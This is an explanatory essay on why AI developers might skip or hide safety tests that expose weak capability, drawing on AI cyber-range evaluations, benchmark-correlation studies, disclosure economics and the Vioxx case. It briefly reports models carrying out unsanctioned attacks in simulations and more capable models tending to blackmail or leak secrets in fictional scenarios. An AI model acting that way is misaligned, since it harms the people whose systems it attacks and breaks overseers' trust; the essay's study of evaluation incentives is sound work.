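# Why AI Developers May Avoid Safety Tests That Could Reveal Weak Capabilities

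## What a safety test reveals about capability

AI developers test their systems for danger by checking, for example, whether a model can help someone break into a computer network and whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get around them. Such tests also measure how good the product is, because much of what makes a model dangerous also makes it useful. A developer that suspects its model is weaker than advertised therefore has a commercial reason to avoid a rigorous safety test or keep the result private. The idea that developers act on this reason is a hypothesis, and a missing test can have other explanations. Testing costs money and delays a release, the results can expose trade secrets or help attackers, and a bad result can be used against the developer in a lawsuit.

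The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and measures whether AI models can break into them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models on the institute's hardest range. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in eleven, with its twelfth stopped by an unrelated infrastructure fault.

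Each model started on a single machine with access to the network but no login for it. Its goal was to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research division. AISI had not planted a way in, so the models had to find weaknesses themselves and build or repair their own tools. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

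AISI ran this test to learn how dangerous the models were, but a company choosing a model for long, difficult engineering work could use the same results to compare the models' performance and prices. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no human defenders were on duty, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These conditions make it hard to predict what would happen at a real company, but they matter much less for ranking the three models, because all of them attacked the same network.

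Other testers get similar rankings. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing firm Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges and 39% on the hard ones, up from Sol's 14% and 17%. Hacking takes programming, planning and recovery from mistakes, and customers pay for the same skills in an AI that writes software. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published hacking scores in the same table as scores for software engineering, science and mathematics.

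### Some definitions

A *safety evaluation* is a test of whether an AI system can cause harm, tends to cause harm, or resists misuse. An *informative test* is one whose results could change what a well-informed buyer or regulator believes about the product. A test can stop being informative as more models pass it. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, from the US developer Anthropic, was the first model to finish an easier range called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By that summer four publicly released closed models had done it, so a buyer now learns little from hearing that a leading model passed.

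Results also depend on *elicitation*, testers' efforts to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and fine-tuning (extra training on selected examples). Elicitation also includes how long testers let the model work. AISI found that raising the cap on computing power in a test changes the measured capability, and a tester who stops a model early gets a lower score.

A *shortfall* is a gap between what a developer claims for a product and what testers measure. Developers don't advertise their models as good at hacking, so a poor hacking score is not in itself a shortfall. It becomes evidence of one if the developer claims that the model matches the best at programming.

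Developers report test results, limits and safeguards in a document called a *system card*. A similar document, the model card, accompanies models that anyone can download. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that model cards' sections on risks and limitations are optional and often thin.

### What different tests reveal about quality

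Tests of dangerous capability, such as Zero Energy, are the safety tests most like a product review. In tests of harmful tendencies, researchers give a model the chance to do something harmful and record how often it does. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared results of this second kind with models' ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and found almost no relation (a correlation of about 0.10, where 1 would be a perfect match). A buyer can therefore learn little about a model's skill from a bad result, but can use it to help judge whether to leave the model unsupervised with company systems. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which later did so well on Zero Energy, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

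To test safeguards, testers send harmful requests and count how many get through. The results can be unrelated to the abilities of the underlying model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned perfect scores only because filters blocked the prompts before the models received them. A filter that strict might also block legitimate customers, and testers who use only harmful prompts wouldn't detect that problem.

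Reliability tests measure how often a system gets things wrong in ordinary work. Safety and quality are almost the same in these tests, since an invented drug dose is both a hazard and a defect. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the Beijing developer Moonshot AI found that false claims in its model's answers fell from 23.4% to 8.3% between one version and the next. Moonshot presented this as a reason to use the new model.

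If developers avoid tests for fear of looking weak, they would be most likely to avoid tests of dangerous capability and reliability. A developer with a mediocre but well-behaved model has little to fear from a test of how the model tends to behave.

### Why a low score is hard to read

A model can score low on a test for dangerous capabilities because it cannot do the task or because it refuses to. Telling which requires testing the model both before and after the developer adds safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues for publishing both results and uses four models that were current in early 2025 as examples. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough to get past the safeguards. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

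OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the mild questions correctly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and the other three with fewer than 15%. Judged by compliance alone, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look about equally safe, but o1 scored much higher on knowledge, so a failure of its safeguards would matter more. Google could have argued that Gemini had little dangerous knowledge to protect, but that would have drawn attention to the lowest knowledge score of the four.

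A joint British and American test in July 2026 removed most of this ambiguity. CAISI (2026) and AISI examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The testers disabled the safeguards on the US models they used for comparison, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so refusal cannot explain its score. Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's software for running web code, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best US models. The institutes called the evaluation preliminary, but it showed clearly enough that Kimi K3 was weaker than the leading models and that its safeguards did not block the misuse they tested.

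That is one of four possible combinations of capability and safety, and each pleases and harms different people.

| | Acceptable safety | Unacceptable safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong capability** | Customers get a good product and regulators have little to object to. The developer pays for the safeguards. | Some customers still want the model, and so do attackers. The developer faces delay or restrictions, and the public carries the risk. |
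| **Weak capability** | Regulators can relax for now. The marketing department cannot, and rivals gain. | Rivals gain. The developer looks bad to customers and regulators alike, and the public still carries some risk. |

Signs that a model may have dangerous capabilities can lead its developer to restrict access, delay release or do more safety work. In August 2026, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to the model, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the company delayed releasing the weights because of the cyber risk. OpenAI has a "Critical" threshold for models that can, without human help, build working attacks on previously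 unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems. When OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached that threshold, it scaled up its testing of safeguards and security controls.

Low scores can harm a developer in a different way. The Decoder's headline, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, presented the July test result as a judgment of the product. The article also treated the result as support for an American accusation that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model.

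So a developer can dislike either a high score or a low one. This makes it hard to infer a motive from a missing test, because the record looks the same whichever score the developer feared.

### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

A single score can leave out a lot about a model's capability, as Moonshot's next model shows. The company released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and reported that it solved 81% of the tasks on an in-house hacking test, up from 33.3% for the older Kimi K3. Moonshot also reported that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7%. A reader with only these scores would conclude that Moonshot had improved a great deal but still trailed DeepSeek.

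Moonshot also tested a version of K3.1 Pro that kept all its training material, and it solved 90.5%, compared with 81% for the open release. These are two builds of the same model (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the difference is not a decline over time. Moonshot had noticed hacking ability rising as it scaled up the later stages of training. It traced this to security-related material in the general data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It removed both for the open release but kept the general coding tasks. In the test, each build received source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing.

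The comparison is unusual and useful, but it also benefits Moonshot, which gets credit for restraint while letting customers know that it can build a stronger model than DeepSeek's. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertised a coding score of 65.7%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. Outsiders can test the released weights, but the hacking test is Moonshot's own, and the 90.5% score came from a build it did not release. Fine-tuning might also raise the lower score. AISI studied the removal of hazardous data from open protein models and found the method effective but not always durable after fine-tuning.

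A result of 81% could come from a weaker model, trimmed training data or a tester who gave up early. The developer usually knows which, but other people need comparison figures to tell, and they depend on the developer for most of them.

### Do safety benchmarks measure capability?

The first broad attempt to measure the overlap dates from 2024. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, took 26 chat models and their scores on twelve capability benchmarks (standard tests with a fixed scoring rule). They arranged the scores in a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1. Next they computed the first principal component, *PC₁*, which is the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. The capability score of model *i* is then

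(*B* · *PC₁*)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models. The last step was to rank the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculate how well the two rankings agreed. The measure of agreement was the Spearman correlation, where 100% means the same order and 0% means no relation.

MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions, had a 78.7% correlation with general capability, and Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) had a 62.1% correlation. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers counted anything under 40% as low. By that standard, two common measures of "alignment" were ordinary capability tests. Developers can therefore present a gain in capability as a gain in safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing." Still, both benchmarks measure how much people like a model's answers, and many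 readers would never have called them safety tests.

Later work found that a safety test's correlation with capability can depend on how the test is scored. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. On one benchmark, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. The benchmark's headline score, which rewards catching unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a general-knowledge exam. When only the harmless records that a model correctly labeled safe were counted, the correlation fell to 0.16, even though the models and their answers were the same. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have had a higher headline score than five of the 21 models with valid results.

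A second benchmark measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Of the 18 models tested, Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest, though it is a small model with the second-lowest score on a hard science exam. The scoring rule gives no separate credit for refusing, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Low capability does not fully explain the ranking, however, because the model with the lowest science score ranked near the bottom for safety.

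The commercial motive for avoiding a safety test depends on the test, because the relation between capability and safety can even reverse. In fictional scenarios where models could blackmail someone or leak secrets, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety across 21 models). The sample is small, but if the pattern holds, a developer with a weak model should welcome a blackmail test, because the model would probably pass.

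### Four routes of avoidance

A developer that wants to avoid an informative test can choose not to run it. It can run a weak version, with an easy task or little effort to draw out the model's abilities. It can run a good test and withhold the result, although economists have argued that buyers should treat silence as bad news. It can also prevent outsiders from testing the product, either through its contracts or by refusing them access.

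## Why firms stay silent and why disclosure duties can reduce testing

The claim that buyers should treat silence as bad news comes from a simple model. Suppose many developers sell products whose quality scores range from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Buyers cannot see a product's quality before buying, so a product they expect to score 50 sells for 50. Every developer has tested its product and knows the score. It can publish the score or stay silent, but it can't publish a false score without being caught. Economists call this arrangement *verifiable disclosure*.

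If nobody publishes, every product sells for 50. A developer with a score of 80 can then earn 30 more by publishing, and every other developer above 50 also gains. Once they have all published, the silent products score between 0 and 50, so buyers pay 25 for them. Developers between 25 and 50 now publish as well, and the price of a silent product drops to 12.5. This process, called *unraveling*, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the argument in separate papers in 1981. Golding proved that only full disclosure can last in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information* (1982), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission. In any silent group, the best product is better than the group's average, so its seller would earn more by publishing.

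If AI markets worked like this, a developer would gain nothing by hiding a poor score, and nobody would need a law to make it publish. But the argument holds only if publishing is free, buyers know that the developer has a score, and they infer that a score it withholds is poor.

### When some developers have not tested

Suppose now that only half the developers have tested their products. A buyer who sees no score can't tell whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and disliked the answer. Let t be the price of a product with no published score. A developer that has tested will publish any score above t and hide anything lower. The silent group then contains the untested half, whose products average 50, and a share t/100 of the tested half, whose products average t/2. Buyers pay the average for this mixed group, so

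t = (50 + t²/200) / (1 + t/100)

This rearranges to t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, which gives a t of about 41.4.

About 41% of the tested developers therefore hide their scores. Their products are worth 20.7 on average but sell for 41.4. The untested developers lose money because their products are worth 50 on average and sell for the same price. Buyers overpay for some products and underpay for others, so on average they lose nothing unless they dislike risk. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) credits the underlying result to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye and a 1988 paper by Jung and Kwon.

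The more developers test, the closer the market gets to full unraveling. By Golding's formula, a silent product sells for 48.7 if 10% of developers have tested and for 24 if 90% have. Buyers should therefore be more suspicious of a missing score on a test that nearly everyone runs than of one on a new or expensive test.

If a developer earned a reputation for publishing every test result, buyers would believe it when it said it had not tested a product, and would pay 50 instead of 41.4. Golding doubted that this would usually work, because the developer could profit from its reputation by selling a worthless product as an untested one. Buyers would notice only after many sales that too many of its "untested" products were bad. He thought the reputation would be worth more to firms that sign long contracts, since publishing a bad result does not lower the price until the contract comes up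 for renewal.

### Publishing costs and trusting buyers

Publishing a result costs money even when the test is already done. Lawyers have to review the report, an independent party may have to confirm it, and rivals can learn from it. Suppose again that all developers know their scores, but publishing now costs 10. A developer with a score of 20 nets 10 by publishing. Products that score below 20 average 10, so the developer would get the same amount by staying silent. Everyone below 20 stays silent, and unraveling stops there. In the market where half the developers have not tested, the same cost raises the score needed for publication from 41.4 to 51.8, so even some above-average products have no published score, and a buyer who took every missing score as a sign of poor quality would misjudge them.

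Buyers can also be too trusting. If they always assumed that a product with no published score was average, its price would stay at 50 and every developer with a lower score would hide that score. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Those who withheld information were, on average, right about how the others would react. A company that buys an AI model rarely learns what an unpublished test found, so it gets little of the feedback that might make it more suspicious.

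In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (January 2026), Erlei, Cau and colleagues studied how people choose among AI systems of unknown quality. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, they could rely on themselves or hand the choice to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

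Some participants saw only the systems' names. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates barely improved over 30 rounds of feedback. Others also saw an accuracy label, which identified two-thirds of the bad systems but made the remaining third look good. These participants delegated about as often as the first group but chose better systems. On each set of ten decisions, they earned the equivalent of 1.2 more correct answers when three systems were bad and 0.8 more when six were. With nine bad systems, the gain was small and not statistically significant.

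In another group, with nine bad systems, 30 participants saw enough information to identify the good system with certainty. They still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to AI and lost about a fifth of what they could have earned. A developer with an excellent, fully proven product might therefore earn less from a good test result than the simple model predicts.

The experiment gives some evidence about what buyers assume about products with no score. When most systems were bad, participants thought too well of them. If real buyers make the same mistake, developers will find it easiest to hide bad results in markets where most products are bad. The experiment did not test unraveling, because the researchers, not sellers, decided what participants saw.

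### Making the test a choice

Now each developer decides whether to test, which costs 10 for half of them and 60 for the rest. Under *voluntary disclosure*, a developer may reveal or withhold any result it holds. If the half with the cheaper test go ahead, a developer that stays silent again sells for 41.4. A developer that tests has a 58.6% chance of scoring above 41.4, in which case it gains 29.3 on average. Otherwise it stays silent and sells for 41.4, as if it had never tested. The test is therefore worth about 17.2, which is more than 10 and less than 60, so exactly half the developers test.

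Under *mandatory disclosure*, a developer must reveal any result it holds, but it does not have to test. If everyone obeys, a product without a score must be untested, so buyers pay 50 for it. A developer that tests must publish its score, which will also average 50. Testing therefore brings no expected gain, even before its cost, so no developer tests and no scores are published.

The value of 17.2 depends on buyers not knowing who has tested. If they could see that a developer had run the test, they would assume an unpublished score was low, and unraveling would lead the developer to publish. The developer would then expect 50 with or without the test. DeMarzo and colleagues found that such a seller avoids any test that costs money, but will pay for one when buyers can't see whether it has tested. A voluntary program that named every product it tested but let developers withhold the scores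 could therefore discourage testing almost as much as a duty to publish.

The value of testing to a developer also depends on whether its rivals test. If every other developer tests, buyers assume that a product with no disclosed result is worthless, and a test is worth 50. If nobody else tests, buyers don't hold the lack of a result against a product, and a test is worth only 12.5. Golding showed that when a test costs every firm the same amount, and that amount is between those two values, the market can settle with everyone testing or with no one testing. At a cost of 20, for example, each developer would test if the others did and would not if they didn't. Developers might therefore have nothing to hide even if none of them runs a certain test.

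### When buyers expect too much or too little

In these calculations, buyers judge untested products correctly on average. Suppose instead that marketing has convinced them that a product with no published score is worth 70, although such products average 50. Buyers still trust published scores, so a product that scores 60 sells for 60.

A developer that is allowed to hide its score now gains from testing only if the score beats 70. The chance of that is 30% and the average gain is 15, so the test is worth 4.5. A developer that must publish its score gives up a price of 70 for one equal to the score, which averages 50, so it loses 20 on average by testing. It would therefore turn down a free test and pay up to 20 to avoid one.

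A regulator or a large customer can also lower expectations, for instance by treating every untested product as if it scored 30. A developer then gains an average of 20 by testing if it must publish its score, and 24.5 if it may hide it.

| What buyers pay when they see no score | Value of a test if the developer may hide the score | Value of a test if the developer must publish |
|---|---|---|
| 30, because a rule or a customer marks untested products down | 24.5 | 20 |
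| The correct average (41.4 if developers may hide scores, 50 if they must publish) | 17.2 | 0 |
| 70, because of marketing | 4.5 | −20 |

These numbers are illustrative, but raising what buyers will pay for an untested product always makes a test less valuable, whichever rule applies. Inflated expectations can therefore stop developers from testing even where no law requires them to publish anything. In the example, developers would skip any test that costs more than 4.5.

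Daughety and Reinganum (2008) found a similar effect in a model of a firm that knows how safe its product is and can either pay to disclose this or signal it through its price. Adding a small number of naively optimistic consumers reduced the firm's incentive to disclose, and adding naively pessimistic ones increased it. The firm already knows how safe its product is, so the model supports the effect on publishing results more directly than the effect on running tests.

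Some untested products are good, so if untested products are marked down, customers who believe the lower figure will pass up some they should have bought. A small developer whose test would cost 25 still wouldn't run it under a duty to publish, and would have to sell an average product for 30.

### Polinsky and Shavell's comparison of the two rules

In the worked example, the tests don't benefit society. Every product sells whatever its score, so a test only changes how much each developer earns. Golding made this point about his own model for the case where buyers don't mind risk. Judging a disclosure rule requires a model in which information changes who buys.

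*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) presents a model in which each firm sells a different product that will cause some amount of harm, h. Everyone knows the average harm, E(h), and a firm can learn the true figure for its own product at a cost that differs from firm to firm. Consumers value the product differently, and each buys it if its value to them covers the price plus the harm they expect. Society benefits when consumers learn h, because good news leads more people to buy a product that is worth having and bad news keeps people from buying one that is not. The same reasoning applies to disappointing quality, which also reduces what the buyer gets.

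**Mandatory disclosure.** Let π(h) be the firm's profit when consumers know that the harm is h. A firm that does not test earns π(E(h)), because consumers assume average harm. The value of the test to the firm is

E[π(h)] − π(E(h))

In the worked example this was zero, but here it is positive because the firm can change its price. Suppose the firm learns h and cuts its price by one dollar for every dollar of harm above the average, or raises it by one dollar for every dollar below. The total cost to consumers, price plus harm, stays the same, so the same number of people buy. The price changes average out to zero, so average profit stays the same too. The firm can earn more by instead setting prices so that it sells to more people when harm is low and to fewer when harm is high.

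But the firm does not receive all the benefit. Suppose demand is a straight line, so that the firm sells q units at a price of a − bq, and each unit costs c to make. When the harm per unit, h, is known, the firm's maximum profit is (a − c − h)²/4b, and the most society could gain from the product is (a − c − h)²/2b. Averaging these over the possible values of h and subtracting what each side would get without the information gives the value of the test, which is Var(h)/4b to the firm and Var(h)/2b to society, where Var(h) is the variance of the harm. Because the firm gets only half the social value, it will skip some tests that are worth more to society than they cost. This one-half share holds only for straight-line demand. Polinsky and Shavell give an example with two kinds of consumer in which the test is worth 0.22 to the firm and only 0.18 to society, because knowing h helps the firm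 take a larger share of what consumers gain.

**Voluntary disclosure.** Consumers now suspect silent firms, so they assume a harm of E(h|N), the average among firms that disclose nothing. This is higher than E(h). A firm that tests publishes only if its harm is below that level, and the value of the test is the extra profit it makes in those cases:

∫ [π(h) − π(E(h|N))] f(h) dh, for h from 0 to E(h|N)

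Here f(h) describes how likely each level of harm is. The value of testing is always higher under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure, because a firm that tests can hide bad news and a firm that does not test suffers from the suspicion that it is hiding some. In the worked example, each effect contributes 8.6 of the 17.2. Part of the incentive to test under voluntary disclosure is therefore a penalty on honest firms that have nothing to report.

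Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure informs consumers of bad test results and helps them judge untested products fairly, while voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, and some of them find and publish good results. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate this with two examples. In both, 90% of consumers value the product at 5 and 10% value it at 7, production is free, and the harm is either 4 or 6. A test costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the rest.

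| | Harm is probably low (80% chance of 4) | Harm is probably high (25% chance of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a test, mandatory disclosure | 0.22 | 0.175 |
| Value of a test, voluntary disclosure | 0.53 | 0.218 |
| Who tests | Firms with cheap tests, under either rule | Firms with cheap tests, under voluntary disclosure only |
| Social welfare, mandatory disclosure | 0.79 | 0.150 |
| Social welfare, voluntary disclosure | 0.70 | 0.163 |

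When harm is probably low, the same firms test under both rules, and mandatory disclosure does better because consumers learn about the bad products. When harm is probably high, a duty to disclose lowers the value of a test from 0.218 to 0.175, just below its cost of 0.2. All firms then stop testing, and consumers who would have benefited from the safer products never learn which ones they are. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which rule is better. A policymaker would need to know how many firms are close to the point where a duty to disclose would stop them from testing.

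Under a negligence rule, a firm is liable for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. If courts set the standard well, firms meet it and pay nothing. Consumers still bear the harm and want to know about it, so the comparison between the two rules stays the same.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for all harm, however careful it was. Consumers expect full compensation, so they don't care how risky the product is, and a duty to disclose makes no difference. The firm still has a reason to test, because it needs to know how much compensation to build into its price. If users can reduce the harm by taking precautions, the firm will also want to publish bad results, because those precautions reduce the compensation it pays.

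Strict liability would do less to encourage tests that reveal weak performance, because a mediocre AI model usually disappoints customers without injuring them. A warranty would suit those customers better, but Bar-Gill and Porat's 2017 draft of *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* explains why warranties rarely solve the problem. Buyers worry about every possible defect, and a warranty that covered them all would leave the seller with risks it is badly placed to bear.

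Liability can also lead firms to test too little or too much. Golding noted that it might discourage firms from acquiring information. Friehe and Schulte, in *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, studied liability combined with a regulator that approves products. They found that a firm may test too little if it is not fully liable for the harm, and may test too much whether or not it is fully liable.

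### Developers who already suspect the answer

An earlier paper by one of the same economists, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994), was more favorable to mandatory disclosure. It concluded that sellers who can keep results to themselves have too much incentive to investigate, and that requiring them to disclose is desirable. The two papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about who benefits from the information. In the 1994 model, the seller has all the bargaining power and captures the full value of what it learns, so a duty to disclose gives it the right incentive to investigate. In the later model, consumers keep part of that value, so a firm under the same duty tests too little. The later model fits AI developers better because they compete for customers and charge many of them the same price.

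Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite's 1985 paper *Quality Testing and Disclosure* studies tests that cost nothing. In the worked example, if the test were free and disclosure voluntary, every developer would test, since the result could only help. Buyers would know this and assume that a silent developer had a bad result, which would push all but the worst performers to publish. If developers had to publish their results, they would have no reason to run even a free test, and a developer whose marketing had raised expectations would have a reason to refuse. Cost can't explain why a firm would skip a free test, so cheap tests are a good place to look for evidence of other motives.

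All these models assume that the seller initially knows no more than the buyer. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020) dropped that assumption in the published version of *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*. In their example, a homeowner suspects that there is water under the house and could hire a surveyor to check. If the survey finds water, the owner can repair the foundations. With a duty to disclose the survey, homeowners who expect bad news avoid it, even though their houses are the most likely to need repairs, because without one buyers can't tell their houses from better ones. Homeowners who expect good news pay for unnecessary surveys so that buyers won't confuse their houses with worse ones.

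The worked example can show how strong this effect might be. Suppose half the developers know from experience that their products score above 50, and the other half know theirs score below 50. Buyers can't tell which are which. Half of the strong developers can't afford the test, and the rest test and publish. If none of the weak developers test, the products without a score are a mix of strong and weak ones and sell for 41.7.

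A weak developer that must publish its score would exchange this price of 41.7 for a score that averages 25, so it expects to lose 16.7 by testing. If it may hide the score, it gains only when the score lands between 41.7 and 50. The test is then worth about 0.7, compared with 17.2 in the earlier calculation for a developer that had no idea how good its product was. Almost any real testing cost would deter the weak developer. Letting developers stay silent therefore removes the penalty for testing but gives weak ones very little reason to test.

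Bar-Gill and Porat found that mandatory disclosure is still better in their simplest model, because under voluntary disclosure sellers hide bad news from buyers who could use it to make repairs. Voluntary disclosure can be better when testing costs vary among sellers or when the seller can make improvements before the sale. It can also be better if buyers infer a problem from the seller's silence and make repairs without proof, as a buyer might treat a whole house for termites.

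They also propose a compromise in which the seller must disclose what it knows, but only after the buyer has signed the contract. The seller can then test without risking the sale, and the buyer still learns what needs fixing. This rule gives sellers more incentive to test than ordinary mandatory disclosure does, but less than voluntary disclosure. It would need safeguards, for example against contracts that let the buyer cancel once the seller discloses a problem.

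*Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains* (Wong, Yang and Zhukov, 2024) also finds that the best rule depends on what the firm already knows. It studies firms that can investigate the social and environmental effects of their suppliers. If a firm does not already know these effects, the market learns most when the firm can investigate in secret and choose what to publish. If it does, the market learns most when the investigation is visible and the firm must publish what it finds. An AI developer probably falls between these cases. It uses its own model every day and has a fair idea of how well the model writes code, but it may know little about whether the model could help with a rare kind of attack.

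### Which assumptions hold for AI

**Outsiders can verify the results.** Polinsky and Shavell assume that a firm can prove what it found, for example by having a reputable independent body confirm the result. This is often difficult in AI, since outsiders can't repeat a test on an unreleased build such as Moonshot's. If buyers doubt published scores, a good score raises the price less. Suppose that in the original example buyers adjust their price only halfway toward a published score. If they still pay 41.4 when a firm publishes nothing, the value of a test falls from 17.2 to 8.6. A developer might then skip the test because buyers would doubt a good result.

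A duty to publish test results has little effect unless regulators can tell who has tested. Otherwise, a developer can run a test, delete the result and claim that it never ran one. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the government can sometimes find out by issuing subpoenas and making people testify under oath. They doubt that a private auditor could certify that a firm has *not* tested. Bar-Gill and Porat point out that voluntary disclosure turns into mandatory disclosure if the law makes a seller answer truthfully when a buyer asks whether the seller investigated and got bad news.

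Strict enforcement of a duty to publish gives developers more reason to avoid learning what their models can do, but only if they can avoid it. Developers have to measure programming and reasoning while they build a model, and Moonshot noticed its model's hacking ability rising during training. A duty to publish would probably not stop measurements that developers need for their own work. It is more likely to discourage specialized safety tests that they could skip without harming the product.

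**Testing can help fix the product.** In the worked example, a test reveals quality but does not change it. Suppose instead a developer whose product scores below 50 can use the results to raise the score by 20, at a cost of 5. If buyers judge untested products correctly, a test under mandatory disclosure is now worth 7.5 instead of nothing. If marketing has led buyers to expect 70, the developer still expects to lose 12.5 by testing.

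Under voluntary disclosure, the developer will fix only some products. If a product without a published score sells for 41.4, a developer whose product scores 35 will pay for the repair, because it can then publish a score of 55. A developer whose product scores 10 will not, because publishing a score of 30 would still bring a lower price than staying silent. If products without a published score sell for 70, no repair is worth making, since even a product that started just below 50 would end up just below 70. Under a duty to publish, any developer that did test would find the repair worthwhile, however bad the product was. Voluntary disclosure does more to encourage testing, but it can leave the worst products unrepaired. Concern for customers or fear of being sued could still lead a developer to fix them.

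*Mandatory testing* requires a firm to run a specified test whether or not it wants the answer, so the firm can't choose to stay ignorant. Golding gives an example, shown here on the 0–100 scale. Firms can spend 1.6 more per product to raise average quality from 50 to 75. A test costs 20.3 and gives a clear result three times out of four. No firm improves its product without testing, because it would earn nothing from an improvement it couldn't prove. Improving and testing together would bring in 18.75 but cost 21.9, so firms don't do that either.

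Once the government requires every firm to test, each firm pays for the test whether or not it improves its product, and it can gain 18.75 by spending another 1.6 on quality. All the firms therefore improve their products, and society gains 3.1 per product after paying for the tests. If each test cost 25 instead of 20.3, firms would still improve their products, but society would lose 1.6 per product.

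## Studies that firms chose not to run

A firm can lose money by testing a product that buyers already think well of, as the worked example showed. Firms that act on that reasoning are hard to catch, because a decision not to run a study rarely leaves a public trace. The painkiller Vioxx is an exception. Thousands of patients sued its maker, the US drug company Merck, and the lawsuits made about 20 million pages of internal documents public, according to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* (2008).

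### What the early Vioxx trials could detect

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, while blocking COX-1 can damage the stomach but also makes blood less likely to clot. Vioxx (rofecoxib) blocks mainly COX-2, so Merck hoped it would cause less stomach bleeding. It relieved pain no better than the older drugs, and its main selling point was safety.

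The same chemistry gave Merck's scientists reason to consider the risk of heart attacks. *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), the record of a Senate Finance Committee hearing in November 2004, includes testimony from Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist who had read internal documents that the committee gave him. He said that by November 1996, Merck's scientists were discussing whether Vioxx patients would have more heart attacks than patients on older painkillers, which might protect the heart by reducing clotting.

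In early 1997, Merck scientists discussed how to design trials of Vioxx. If patients could take aspirin, Vioxx might show no advantage for the stomach, but if they couldn't, the Vioxx group might have more heart attacks, which one scientist wrote would "kill the drug." Singh testified that the scientists explored designs that would exclude people with weak hearts so that the problem would not be evident. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, replied that the 1996 discussions reflected a belief that older painkillers protect the heart. He said nobody at that time had even a theory that drugs like Vioxx could harm it.

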